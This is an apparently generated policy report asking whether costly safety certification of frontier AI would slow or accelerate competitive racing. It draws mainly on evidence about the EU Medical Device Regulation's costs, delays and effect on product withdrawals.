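# Do costly safety certification regimes accelerate or slow competitive AI racing?

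## Certification, concentration and racing explained

Premarket certification bars a product from sale until an authorised body has checked evidence that it is safe. Governments require it for medicines, aircraft and medical devices. In recent years some researchers, executives and legislators have proposed it for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, mainly to keep dangerous systems from reaching the public. Costly certification also changes which companies can afford to compete. This side effect matters more in AI than in most industries because safety researchers worry about competition itself, since a company that expects to lose to a rival has a reason to cut its testing short.

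Expensive certification might ease competitive pressure by driving out weaker developers and leaving a few strong ones, but each departure also makes winning more attractive to those that remain. Suppose four equally matched companies pursue one large prize, and the cost of certification drives one out. Each survivor's chance of winning rises from one in four to one in three, and the eventual winner will have fewer rivals to share the market with. A survivor might take more care because it now has more to lose from an accident, or it might just as well spend more on speed because the reward for finishing first has grown. The number of competitors alone is not enough to predict which response will prevail.

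### Certification, liability and reporting

Writers on AI policy usually call premarket certification "licensing" or "approval regulation". *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early case for it, proposed requiring frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to get a government licence before deploying a new model widely, and potentially before developing one. Its precedents were air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), which worked out a detailed scheme, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate.

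Proposals differ on when certification should be required. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers requiring it before training, before the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and before customers get access through a programming interface. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would first have companies notify the government of a planned training run, and later have them submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. In time, they might need approval in advance, as they would for a rocket launch. The timing matters a good deal for racing, because certification required only before sale, as it is for medical devices, delays a company's income but lets it keep building. Requiring certification before training also stops the company from building the model until it is granted.

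Liability applies after harm occurs. Anyone may sell a product, but a seller whose product injures people owes them damages, and the prospect of paying is supposed to induce care. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) named four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Liability looks better when a company understands its product better than any official does, while regulation looks better when the company is poor or the harm is hard to trace. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell concluded that using both is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge of the risk and companies can escape part of the damages.

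Firms' ability to pay damages is a particular worry with AI because the feared accidents are very large. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the concept of "judgment-proof" firms to frontier AI. These firms lack the assets to compensate their victims fully, so they have little to lose from a lawsuit beyond what they own. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives liability a large role but notes that tort law acts after the fact and cannot prevent every harm.

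Certification and liability also affect small companies differently. A company's exposure to damages tends to grow with the number of units it sells, and a company with few assets cannot lose more than it has. But a company must pay for certification before its first sale, however few units it goes on to sell. A legislature that moves from liability towards certification will therefore probably shift some of the burden towards small sellers, even if total spending on safety stays the same.

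Reporting duties are lighter than either. A company must tell an authority about its plans or about accidents, but it doesn't need permission to sell. Real regimes mix all of these. Besides certification, the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to report incidents and to hold financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk of the device and the size of the enterprise. Any effect the MDR has had on the device market is therefore not due to certification alone.

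### Fixed cost and concentration

A fixed cost stays the same however many units a company sells. Suppose a certificate costs €200,000. A manufacturer that sells 100,000 units over the life of the certificate can recover the money by adding €2 to the price of each. A manufacturer that sells 400 units has to add €500, and at that price it may have no buyers. The increase depends on how well the product sells, and only indirectly on the size of the company. A multinational would pay the same sum as a family firm to certify a rarely used catheter. It can afford the sum more easily, but it has no better commercial reason to pay it. The first effect of a costly certificate may therefore be that companies drop products that sell poorly, while all of the companies stay in business.

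Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. Economists often measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index: take each firm's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares. Four equal firms have 25% each, which gives

4 × 25² = 2,500.

One firm with 70% and three with 10% give

70² + 3 × 10² = 4,900 + 300 = 5,200.

Both markets contain four firms, yet the lopsided one scores more than twice as high. A monopoly scores 10,000, and dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four for the even market and about 1.9 for the lopsided one. If one of the 10% firms leaves the lopsided market and the others pick up its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to roughly 6,300.

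The index depends heavily on how the market is defined. It can be close to zero for an industry with thousands of sellers even if a single company supplies every unit of a particular device. The index also measures sales, whereas an AI race is about capability, so a laboratory with hardly any customers may still be the rival that everyone else is trying to beat.

### Racing and coordination

In this report, racing means competition in which developers give up safety to finish sooner than their rivals. Working fast is not racing if nobody skimps on precautions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reduces racing to a choice between Safe and Unsafe development, where Unsafe is faster and offers a chance to catch up.

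*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models racing more exactly. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (full speed). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate between zero and one. The key quantity is the gap between the leading firm's capability and this threshold. If the threshold rises at a rate of 0.4, a leader at full speed adds 0.6 to the gap in each unit of time, while a leader that pauses subtracts 0.4, provided its rival does not overtake it in the meantime. The risk of being overtaken is why a firm may hesitate to pause alone.

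Coordination means that rivals hold to shared safety limits that each would be tempted to break alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the development of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. A certification rule could do part of this job without any agreement among the companies, because it would impose a minimum level of precaution, called a safety floor, on every developer it covers. However, it would not bind developers outside its reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) grants that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, but finds this hard to do beyond a state's borders, and the race it discusses is between the United States and China.

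### Why the EU rewrote its device rules

No country has run a costly certification regime for frontier AI long enough to study, so the evidence on how certification affects an industry has to come from other industries. Much of it comes from the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which was adopted in response to failures under earlier rules that already required certificates.

Under the EU's 1990s directives, no public regulator authorised medical devices before they went on sale, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)542* (2012). The manufacturer of a medium- or high-risk device went instead to a notified body, an often private organisation that an EU state authorises to assess devices and issue certificates. One of these bodies, the German company TÜV Rheinland, certified the breast implants of a French manufacturer, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For several years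 PIP filled implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone in the approved design. The industrial gel was seven times cheaper, according to AFP's *EU takes steps to improve breast implant safety* (2017), and prone to rupture. More than 400,000 women worldwide received the implants, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*. In January 2017, AFP reported, a court in Toulouse ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 20,000 of them a provisional €3,000 each, a total of €60 million.

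Metal-on-metal hip replacements failed in a different way. Their surfaces wore against each other and shed metal particles, which weakened the surrounding tissue and bone. *The need of innovation and of preservation of well-established techniques* describes how manufacturers often won approval by arguing that the design was equivalent to established implants, while advertising it to surgeons and patients as new. Long-term clinical studies had not tested the claim. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745* (2025) adds surgical mesh for pelvic repair to the list of devices with safety problems, and attributes the failures to limited clinical data, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting once devices were in use.

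The PIP scandal is a weaker argument for stricter premarket checks than its fame suggests. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on the Revision of the Regulatory Framework for Medical Devices* (2012) shows that a revision was already under way, with a public consultation in 2008, before the PIP findings reached the Commission at the end of 2011. The European Parliament responded to the scandal by asking for authorisation before sale, at least for the riskier classes of device. The Commission declined because it saw no evidence that government authorisation would have stopped a manufacturer from cheating after approval. It concluded instead that products already on the market needed better checks. The hips are a stronger argument for demanding more proof before sale, because the evidence missing in that case was clinical. The MDR does require more proof, above all in the clinical evaluation,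 the manufacturer's documented assessment of clinical data on a device's safety and performance.

The Commission proposed the new law in September 2012, and the EU adopted it on 5 April 2017. It entered into force on 25 May 2017 (Gandjour, *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, 2026), but manufacturers did not have to comply until 26 May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. Legacy devices, those certified under the old directives, may stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class and on certain conditions. In December 2025 the Commission proposed lightening the rules (European Commission, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025), and the Parliament is due to vote on the simplification in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación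 de los reglamentos*, 2026).

### What devices can and cannot show about AI

The medical device industry is a good place to look for the effects of costly certification because many of its firms might struggle to pay for it. The European Commission counts more than 38,000 medical technology companies in Europe. About 90% are small or medium-sized, and most of those employ fewer than 50 people. The rules also tightened a lot, from a low starting point. Under the earlier directives, according to the Commission, European patients could get innovative devices several years before Americans, sometimes on insufficient evidence. And many devices, like AI models, are soon replaced. The average product life was 18 months, according to industry figures in the Commission's 2012 assessment, although a hip implant or heart valve can stay unchanged for years.

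Any before-and-after comparison of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also picks up the effects of other changes. The pandemic arrived in the middle of the transition. European Commission records show that stricter supervision of notified bodies began well before the MDR, with joint assessments from 2013. The Commission judged that it lacked the data to work out what would have happened without the new law.

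The main difference between medical devices and AI is the prize. Device makers compete, sometimes fiercely, but they are not usually racing for one decisive prize. A company that releases the second-best hip implant, or a good one a year late, still sells implants. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes a contest in which every party places enormous value on being the first to attain superintelligence. Valuing the prize that highly can itself weaken the incentive to be careful. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces this mechanism to work by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016. Evidence from devices can therefore show a good deal about who pays for certificates and who drops out, but very little about how the survivors of a race behave.

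The claim that costly certification would calm an AI race needs all of the following links to hold:

1. Cost: certification is expensive relative to what some products or developers earn.
2. Withdrawal: because of that expense, companies withdraw products or leave the market.
3. Concentration: the withdrawals leave the market in fewer hands.
4. Conduct in a race: with fewer rivals, the remaining developers give up less safety for speed.
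5. Coordination: a smaller group finds it easier to agree on shared safety limits and to keep to them.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A fee that would ruin a catheter maker may be trivial for a frontier developer. Companies may pass the cost on to customers instead of withdrawing products. Large manufacturers may drop their minor products and leave those customers to small specialists, which would reduce concentration. Fewer rivals may race harder, for the reasons given at the start, and a small group of companies may find it easier to agree on prices than on safety.

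Certification can also affect a race when no developer drops out. If every company must meet the same minimum safety standard before release, none can launch earlier by skipping the required tests, however many are competing.

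## How the EU certifies medical devices and what it costs

### One device from risk class to renewal

A new hip implant has to go through every stage of the MDR. Its manufacturer first works out the risk class, using rules about how invasive a device is, how long it stays in the body and what it does there. Class I covers the simplest products, such as sticking plasters, most of which companies can sell on their own declaration. Classes IIa and IIb cover medium risks, and class III, which includes hip implants, covers the highest. All devices above class I need a notified body, as do class I devices that are sterile, take measurements or are reusable surgical instruments.

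The manufacturer also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, purchasing, production and complaints, and records showing that staff follow them. The notified body audits the system and issues a certificate for it, which can cover many products. Each class III device, and most class IIb implants, also need a product certificate. To issue one, the notified body reviews the technical documentation, a file of drawings, materials, risk analysis and test results that should show the device meets the safety requirements. For other medium-risk devices, the notified body reviews only a sample of the files.

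The clinical evaluation goes into the same file. The manufacturer gathers published studies, data on similar devices and results from its own patients, and must show that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the data fall short, it must run a clinical investigation, a new study on patients. The MDR requires such a study for implants and class III devices, with some exceptions.

The manufacturer then applies to a notified body, signs an agreement with it and answers its questions, often over several rounds. Refusals are rare. Only three of 152 device makers reported one in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a Commission-funded survey with data to October 2025. The European Commission counted 1,149 refusals in its 2025 evaluation, and in more than half of them the notified body lacked authorisation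 for that type of device. Most of the others involved incomplete files or wrong classification. The cost of assembling an acceptable file therefore probably keeps more products off the market than refusals do.

Once it has its certificates, the manufacturer puts the CE mark on the implant and may sell it throughout the EU. The notified body audits the company every year, at least once every five years without notice. The manufacturer must follow up patients, report serious incidents and, for a class III device, update a safety report every year. Significant changes to a certified device need new approval. Of the 1,319 applications that the surveyed manufacturers had lodged, 779 were for changes. The manufacturer must renew the certificate after five years, although *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the Commission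 now proposes to drop that limit.

### What became stricter than under the directives

Most of these stages existed before the MDR, which mainly increased the evidence required at each. For example, a manufacturer that wants to argue its new hip implant is equivalent to a competitor's now needs a contract for continuing access to the competitor's technical documentation, and competitors have little reason to sign one. A panel of outside experts also gives an opinion on the clinical evidence for certain high-risk devices. Manufacturers of implants and class III devices must publish a summary of their safety and clinical data, and every device must carry a tracking code.

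Notified bodies face closer scrutiny too. Before a notified body can certify anything under the MDR, its national authority and a joint team of Commission and national experts examine it. Most of the faults these teams find concern the body's procedures and staffing.

The law also covers more products. The surveyed manufacturers had about 134,000 older devices on the market, counted by catalogue number, and expected about 15% of them to move into a higher class and need a notified body for the first time. Even a legacy device with a long record of safe use must be recertified. The MDR relaxes some requirements for 12 well-established technologies, including sutures, screws and dental fillings. According to the European Commission, that list has not grown since the law was adopted, and some manufacturers regard the re-evaluation of old products as redundant.

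### How long certification takes and what manufacturers pay

The Austrian National Public Health Institute found that manufacturers most often took six to 12 months to prepare an application. After applying, 42% waited more than three months for a signed agreement. After signing, 54% needed more than 18 months to get both certificates, and a third needed more than two years. A new high-risk device may therefore easily take two to three years to get from the start of the paperwork to the first sale.

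Notified bodies reported shorter times, with 53% saying the wait for both certificates was 13 to 18 months. Both groups could be right, because a manufacturer reports its own case, which may date from the worst years of the transition, while a notified body reports what is typical of its clients.

Manufacturers cause part of the delay. On average, a file spends 58% of the time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body, according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. About 65% of MDR files arrive without at least half of the required information, according to notified bodies' figures reported in Eglovitch's *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026). Some applicants may be careless, but the rules may also be hard to follow. The EU has issued more than 100 guidance documents on the MDR and its sister law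 on diagnostic tests, and only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought the guidance made the law clearer.

The two existing sets of cost figures, from the Commission and the Austrian survey, differ by a factor of three for a first product certificate and seven for a first quality system certificate. The table shows averages from both and medians from the Austrian survey. The Commission's figures are for a manufacturer's first certificate.

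| | Austrian National Public Health Institute, average | Austrian National Public Health Institute, median | European Commission, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product certificate, total initial cost | €194,785 | €100,000 | €616,981 |
| Product certificate, notified body fees | €83,782 | €50,000 | €75,532 |
| Product certificate, yearly upkeep | €46,264 | €30,000 | €48,503 |
| Quality system certificate, total initial cost | €88,867 | €50,000 | €641,878 |
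| Quality system certificate, notified body fees | €56,872 | €32,500 | €43,417 |
| Quality system certificate, yearly upkeep | €40,694 | €30,000 | €73,244 |

Both sources report similar fees for notified bodies and similar costs for maintaining a product certificate. Nearly all of the gap comes from manufacturers' own spending before the first certificate, which the two surveys measured differently. The Austrian National Public Health Institute asked for direct costs. The European Commission interpreted the answers to its survey as covering the full burden of compliance, including staff time, technical documentation and clinical data. A company that includes two years of its engineers' salaries will report a much larger sum than one that counts only invoices.

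Small samples make the gap worse. The Commission's figure of €616,981 came from only 14 manufacturers, and the Austrian one from 46. In samples this small, one expensive case can greatly change the average. Five makers of diagnostic tests reported an average of about €1.2 million for a first quality system certificate. One had paid €5.5 million for a certificate covering many devices, and without that company the average falls to €131,823. The Austrian researchers removed extreme answers before calculating their figure, but the cost of product certificates in their study still ranged from €15,000 to €1.3 million.

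The Commission's figures also show no consistent trend. The latest product certificates cost 38% less than the first ones, which might suggest companies learn from experience, but the latest quality system certificates cost 38% more. Different numbers of companies answered each question, so neither change means much. The Commission treats its cost figures as indicative ranges.

The Austrian figures are safer to calculate with because the sample is larger and medians are available, but they probably understate the full cost. They may leave out staff time. Respondents reported the cost of the clinical evaluation separately (for class III, €77,446 on average and €50,000 at the median), and it is unclear how many also included it in the total for the certificate. Neither source gives the cost of new clinical investigations, which tend to cost more than the evaluation. Both surveys asked about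 certificates already issued, so the averages exclude manufacturers that gave up because of the expected cost.

### How many units pay for a certificate

The number of units that a device must sell each year to cover its certificate is

(initial cost + 5 × yearly upkeep) ÷ (5 × margin per unit),

where the margin is the price minus the cost of making and selling one unit, before any spending on certification. Five years is the life of the certificate. At the Austrian averages the total is

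€194,785 + 5 × €46,264 = €426,105.

With a margin of €1,000 per unit, the manufacturer has to sell about 85 units a year to cover the average cost. Using median costs, the total is €250,000 and the manufacturer has to sell 50 units a year. About half of the average total goes to the notified body, so the manufacturer would still have a substantial fixed cost even if assessments were free.

If a device sells 2,000 units a year, the €426,105 certification cost is spread over 10,000 units and comes to about €43 each, only 4% of the margin. If it sells 20 units a year, the same cost is spread over 100 units and comes to €4,261 each. The second device earns €100,000 before certification and loses about €326,000 after it. Even at the medians it loses €150,000. No plausible saving on fees would make it profitable at that margin, so the manufacturer would have to raise the price steeply, subsidise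 the device from other products or stop selling it.

The margin matters as much as the volume. At a margin of €5,000 per unit, the threshold falls to 17 units a year at the average cost, so the device that sells 20 stays viable. At €200, it rises to 426. A cheap product with modest sales can therefore be at greater risk than an expensive one that surgeons use a few times a month. The threshold also depends on which survey supplies the cost. At a €1,000 margin, using the Commission's average for a first product certificate raises it from 85 units to 172.

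These sums leave out the quality system certificate, which costs about €292,000 over five years at the Austrian averages. A company with one product has to recover all of that from its sales, which raises its threshold from 85 units to 144. A company with ten products can charge a tenth to each, which gives a threshold of 91. So although low sales are the main problem, a small company is worse off than a large one selling the same number of the same device. This advantage is limited by higher certificate fees for large manufacturers, which in the Commission's survey paid on average 165% more than small and medium-sized ones for their latest quality system certificate. The data could not show whether they paid more because their devices were riskier or because they were larger.

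Renewal adds to the cost, but hardly anyone knows yet by how much. Only five manufacturers gave the Austrian researchers a figure for renewing a product certificate. The average was €159,400 and the median €22,000. Most of that difference comes from one manufacturer that reported €663,000, and the other four averaged €33,500. If renewal usually costs closer to the lower figures, a manufacturer that keeps a device on the market for five years will find the next five less expensive, though it will still have to pay for yearly upkeep.

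### The shortage of notified bodies

Notified bodies had to qualify again under the MDR before they could certify anything under it. The European Commission found that this took 1,041 days on average, although the most recent body to finish needed 745. The number of qualified bodies rose from 18 in 2020 to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, according to *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. Demand for new certificates rose much faster, because the makers of old devices needed them at the same time as the makers of new ones. The EU extended the transition partly to relieve the pressure.

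By October 2025 there were 51 notified bodies, and 12 more applications were pending. The Commission concluded that capacity for medical devices was back to roughly its level under the directives, and that those involved no longer saw capacity as a main problem. But the number of bodies is only a rough guide to capacity. At the end of 2025, two of Team-NB's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300. Few bodies can assess some highly complex products, such as powered implants, so manufacturers of these products may still have little choice of body.

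The shortage has since been replaced by spare capacity. According to RAPS's *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR IVDR revision*, notified bodies had been hiring for years and may now have too many staff, because manufacturers are holding back applications in the hope of lighter rules. In 2025 notified bodies cut their in-house assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21%, Eglovitch reports. Training a replacement takes 12 to 18 months. If manufacturers submit their files shortly before the transition ends in 2027 and 2028, the queues could well return.

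Waiting for approval costs manufacturers money even if fees stay the same. Fees weigh most heavily on products that sell poorly, while delay costs the most in absolute terms for products that sell well. If approval arrives six months late, a manufacturer that would have sold 2,000 devices a year at a €1,000 margin forgoes €1 million in that time, more than twice the five-year cost of the certificate. A manufacturer that would have sold 20 a year at the same margin forgoes €10,000. Some of this income is only postponed, but it is lost for good if a rival releases a better product in the meantime.

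Start-ups are an exception because they have to pay their staff while they wait. Ten employees earning €60,000 a year each cost €300,000 over six months, which is more than the average initial cost of a product certificate. An established manufacturer has income from its other products, and if it is waiting to recertify a legacy device, the transitional rules usually let it keep selling that device. Queues therefore favour companies that are already in the market, and a regulator could shorten them without lowering the standard of proof.

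### Whether devices became safer

Authorities learn more about faulty devices than they used to. The European Commission found that between 2022 and 2024, manufacturers' reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% and their periodic safety reports by more than 30%. Authorities now check over eight times as many product samples as before the new rules applied and exchange information on non-compliant products over 25% more often, but the number of on-site inspections has not changed.

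A rise in incident reports could mean that devices are failing more often or that companies are reporting more of the failures. Corrective actions, such as recalls and safety warnings, rose by only about 1% over the same two years, which is more consistent with better reporting than with an increase in defects. But when the Commission asked manufacturers, only 26 of 170 said they were submitting more incident reports than under the directives. A few large companies may account for most of the increase, or companies and authorities may count reports differently.

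The EU has also had no major device safety crisis since the MDR came in, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the regulation works. PIP sold its fraudulent implants for several years before it was stopped, so a similar fraud could be going undetected now. Many devices on the market are also still legacy devices without the stricter certificates. If those have caused no scandal either, the certificates are unlikely to be the reason there hasn't been one.

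Most of the gains that the Commission could measure come from monitoring devices after sale, and the MDR's monitoring rules also apply to legacy devices. These gains are little help in judging the costlier part of the system, which is the proof that manufacturers must supply before they sell a device. That requirement may well have kept some bad implants off the market, but nobody has counted them. Opinion is also divided, with 46% of respondents to the public consultation agreeing that the MDR had helped to protect patients' health.

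A proper test would compare the failure rates of similar devices certified under the old and new rules. The EU lacks the complete counts of devices in use and past incidents needed to calculate these rates. The database meant to provide them was years behind schedule at the end of 2025, and its section for incident reports was not yet in operation.

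## Which devices manufacturers have withdrawn, and why

If a certificate costs roughly the same however well a device sells, manufacturers should mostly drop the devices that sell poorly. The best check on this is a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, which asked manufacturers whether they had stopped producing, marketing or supplying any devices to the EU since 2021. Of 152 device makers, 73 (48%) said they had. Most gave commercial reasons, and only one named recalls or safety concerns.

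### What manufacturers reported

The survey ran from 15 January to 19 March 2026 and covered the period up to 31 October 2025. The European Commission, national authorities and industry associations passed on the link, which also circulated on LinkedIn. Nobody knows how many companies saw it, so there is no response rate. Of the 152 device makers in the sample, 86 had fewer than 50 employees and 36 (24%) had at least 250, compared with about 10% of companies across the industry. This probably raises the 48% somewhat, because larger companies tend to have more products and so are more likely to have dropped at least one.

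Each manufacturer could give several reasons, and the 73 gave two each on average.

| Reason for stopping supply | Manufacturers naming it (of 73) |
|---|---|
| Revenue does not justify the cost of reapproval under the MDR | 46 |
| Low sales | 37 |
| Low profitability | 19 |
| Replacement by updated or new products | 16 |
| End of the product's life cycle | 14 |
| Other | 5 |
| Higher production costs | 3 |
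| Supply chain disruption, or a supplier stopping production | 2 |
| Lack of raw materials or components | 2 |
| Decisions or recommendations by national authorities | 1 |
| Recalls or safety concerns | 1 |

Only the first reason mentions the MDR. The 46 manufacturers that chose it make up 63% of those that stopped supplying a device, but only 30% of the whole sample. Some of the others that stopped may also have done so because of the MDR. A product with low sales may have been worth making until the price of a certificate went up, and a few manufacturers used "other" to complain about notified body fees or a move to a higher risk class. If manufacturers understood their own motives, between 30% and 48% of the sample dropped at least one device because of the MDR.

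These figures count manufacturers, so a company that dropped one of its 500 products counts the same as one that dropped half its range. The institute did not publish the number of devices withdrawn. All 73 companies were also still in business when they answered, so the survey is evidence that companies drop products, but it is little guide to how many have closed.

Respondents mentioned withdrawing medical equipment, including its accessories, software and consumables, 23 times, implanted prostheses and bone-fixing hardware 11 times, and devices for giving or drawing fluids eight times. However, equipment and implants are also among the products made by the largest numbers of respondents, so the ranking partly reflects who answered. Five of the 73 said they had withdrawn devices for rare conditions or other niche uses.

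Makers of diagnostic tests reported even more withdrawals. Of 49 respondents, 30 (61%) had stopped supplying some tests since 2022, and none of them cited recalls or safety concerns as a reason.

### Unprofitable devices or unsafe ones

Taken at face value, the answers suggest that the MDR has mostly removed devices that earned too little, and hardly any that their makers considered dangerous. This fits how rarely notified bodies refuse an application on safety grounds. But a manufacturer that discovers a dangerous fault usually has to act on it whatever the certification rules are, so recalls would probably be a minor reason for withdrawal in any period.

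The commercial answers may also conceal safety problems, because reapproval costs more when a manufacturer has less evidence. Suppose two implants each earn €300,000 over five years before certification costs, and getting and keeping a certificate costs €250,000, the median over that period. The first implant has good patient data, so its maker keeps €50,000 and goes on selling it. The second needs a new clinical study costing another €200,000, so its maker would lose €150,000 and drops it. That maker would truthfully answer that revenue did not justify the cost, even though the deeper problem is that nobody has shown the implant to be safe.

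One respondent, which made screws and plates that hold bones together and are then absorbed by the body, described a similar case. It did not have clinical data for every combination of use, patient group and operation, and it considered the cost of the studies out of proportion to the revenue. The screws and plates may well have been safe, but it is hard to tell without the data.

Low sales and thin evidence also tend to go together. If surgeons use a device on 50 patients a year, it takes 20 years to collect data on 1,000 patients. A rule that demanded clinical proof but charged nothing for the assessment would therefore still affect rarely used devices most, and a fee with no safety test would remove many devices about which little is known. Asking manufacturers why they withdrew a device cannot separate the effect of the fee from the effect of the evidence requirement.

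Manufacturers also have an interest in the answer. Few would want to admit, even in an anonymous survey, that they had sold an unsafe product, and those that believe their products are safe may be wrong. Comparing the incident records of withdrawn devices with those of similar devices that stayed on sale would give better evidence, but none of the surveys collected such records. If the withdrawn devices had failed more often, the MDR would have removed some dangerous products, even if manufacturers withdrew them for financial reasons.

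### What manufacturers planned in 2022

In an earlier survey, from April 2022, the industry's European trade association, MedTech Europe (2022), asked manufacturers about their plans. Certificates under the old directives were then due to lapse by May 2024. The association sent the survey to its member manufacturers and asked national associations to invite theirs. It received 475 responses, 102 from large companies and 373 from small and medium-sized ones, and estimated that the respondents accounted for 60–70% of market revenue. An official EU task force commissioned the survey and wrote some of the questions.

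Fifty-four percent of respondents did not intend to transfer their whole portfolio to the MDR. Those planning cuts expected to drop an average of 33% of their devices, and the average across all manufacturers was 20%. They blamed the cost of recertification, the difficulty of finding clinical evidence for old devices, and staff shortages at their own companies and at the notified bodies.

Yet the same survey's predicted fall in the total number of certified devices was only about 5%. One likely reason is that the 20% is an average over companies, so small companies planning deep cuts could have raised it without much effect on the total. For example, if a company with ten devices drops four and a company with 1,000 drops ten, the average cut is about 20%, but together they lose only 14 of 1,010 devices, or 1.4%.

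Some losses also do not show in the total. Respondents had 493,113 devices with certificates under the old directives and expected to have 481,779 under the MDR, a fall of 2%, though MedTech Europe gave 5% without explaining why. Respondents also had 54,820 devices that would need a certificate for the first time under the MDR. If the expected total includes all of these, at most 427,000 of the previously certified devices would remain, a fall of at least 13%. The loss calculated from this one survey can therefore be 2%, 13% or 20%, depending on what is counted.

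A more recent industry survey is less useful than its date suggests. Four German industry organisations, BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, surveyed manufacturers online between 15 June and 31 August 2025 for *Impact of EU Regulations MDR (2017/745) and IVDR (2017/746)* (2025), and openly aimed to support a revision of the rules. They received answers from 245 manufacturers operating in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, 209 of them headquartered in Germany. About 37% had 250 or more employees. Most made medical devices, but 10% made only diagnostic tests.

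The organisations asked about withdrawals only for devices for rare conditions, which 22 respondents made or had made, so there is no overall share to compare with the 48%. The results do show other signs of pressure: 53% of respondents said they had cut research and development projects over the previous five years because of the new rules, and about 40% had kept innovative products out of the EU. In addition, 38% did not sell certain products in every EU country because of national requirements, such as language rules and separate databases. The MDR did not directly cause these partial absences, and a question about supply to the EU as a whole would not capture them.

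The 2022 plans can therefore be compared only with the Austrian results. In 2022, 54% of manufacturers planned to drop devices because of the MDR. In the Austrian survey, 48% reported having dropped devices for any reason, and 30% cited the cost of reapproval. The 30% is the closer match for the 54%, which suggests that many planned cuts had not happened by October 2025. Some of the difference could come from the samples, because no survey followed the same companies from plan to outcome, but the deadline that manufacturers were planning for in 2022 had also moved.

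### How later deadlines postponed the decision

In March 2023 the EU extended the May 2024 deadline for legacy devices to the end of 2027 for high-risk devices and the end of 2028 for medium-risk ones. It also abolished the date after which suppliers would have had to dispose of old stock. A hospital may therefore still be able to buy a device after its manufacturer has stopped making it, and may not notice the withdrawal until the stock runs out.

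The extension let many manufacturers put off their decisions. By October 2025, 123 of the 152 manufacturers in the Austrian survey had signed agreements with notified bodies for all of their devices. But 38% said that no more than a tenth of the products they meant to transfer had an MDR certificate, while 35% said that more than nine-tenths did. In figures published by the European Commission, 14 of 50 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients had finished certifying everything they intended to, and another 14 said that more than three-quarters had.

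Manufacturers that have signed an agreement can still abandon a device if the notified body asks for an expensive study, so withdrawals could rise as the deadlines approach. But companies probably dropped their least profitable devices first, and those that remain may be better able to bear the cost. Lighter rules could also keep some of the remaining devices on the market. The European Parliament's health committee has approved its version of the Commission's reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, so makers of marginal products have a reason to wait before withdrawing them. The 2025 figures are therefore an interim count and not a sound basis for projecting the final total.

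The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) concluded that the extension had relieved the immediate risk of shortages but had done little about the underlying obstacles.

### Isolating the effect of the MDR

All three surveys relied on companies that chose to answer, and companies that have had trouble with the MDR have more reason to do so. The effect could be large. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 manufacturers have withdrawn a device, and that 20% of these answer a survey but only 10% of the others do. The survey would get 60 answers from the first group and 70 from the second, so 46% of respondents would have withdrawn a device, compared with 30% of all manufacturers. Companies that have closed or left the EU market are unlikely to answer, which biases the results in the other direction.

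Industry sponsorship makes exaggeration more likely. The two trade surveys came from organisations campaigning for changes to the MDR, and their members stood to gain from alarming results. Respondents to the survey in the German-speaking countries also had to report a reduction and its cause in one answer, because the question was about reductions "due to" the new rules. The Austrian survey had a public sponsor and a more neutral question, so its results deserve more weight. But its respondents were also companies with an interest in lighter rules, and MedTech Europe was among the groups that helped review or distribute it.

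Manufacturers also withdraw products when no rule has changed. If products last only 18 months on average, most manufacturers should have discontinued something in the almost five years that the Austrian question covered, yet 52% said they had discontinued nothing. They may not have counted an old model as withdrawn if a new version replaced it, or many may have had only one or two long-lived products. Either way, nobody knows what share would have reported discontinuing a product if the old directives had stayed in force.

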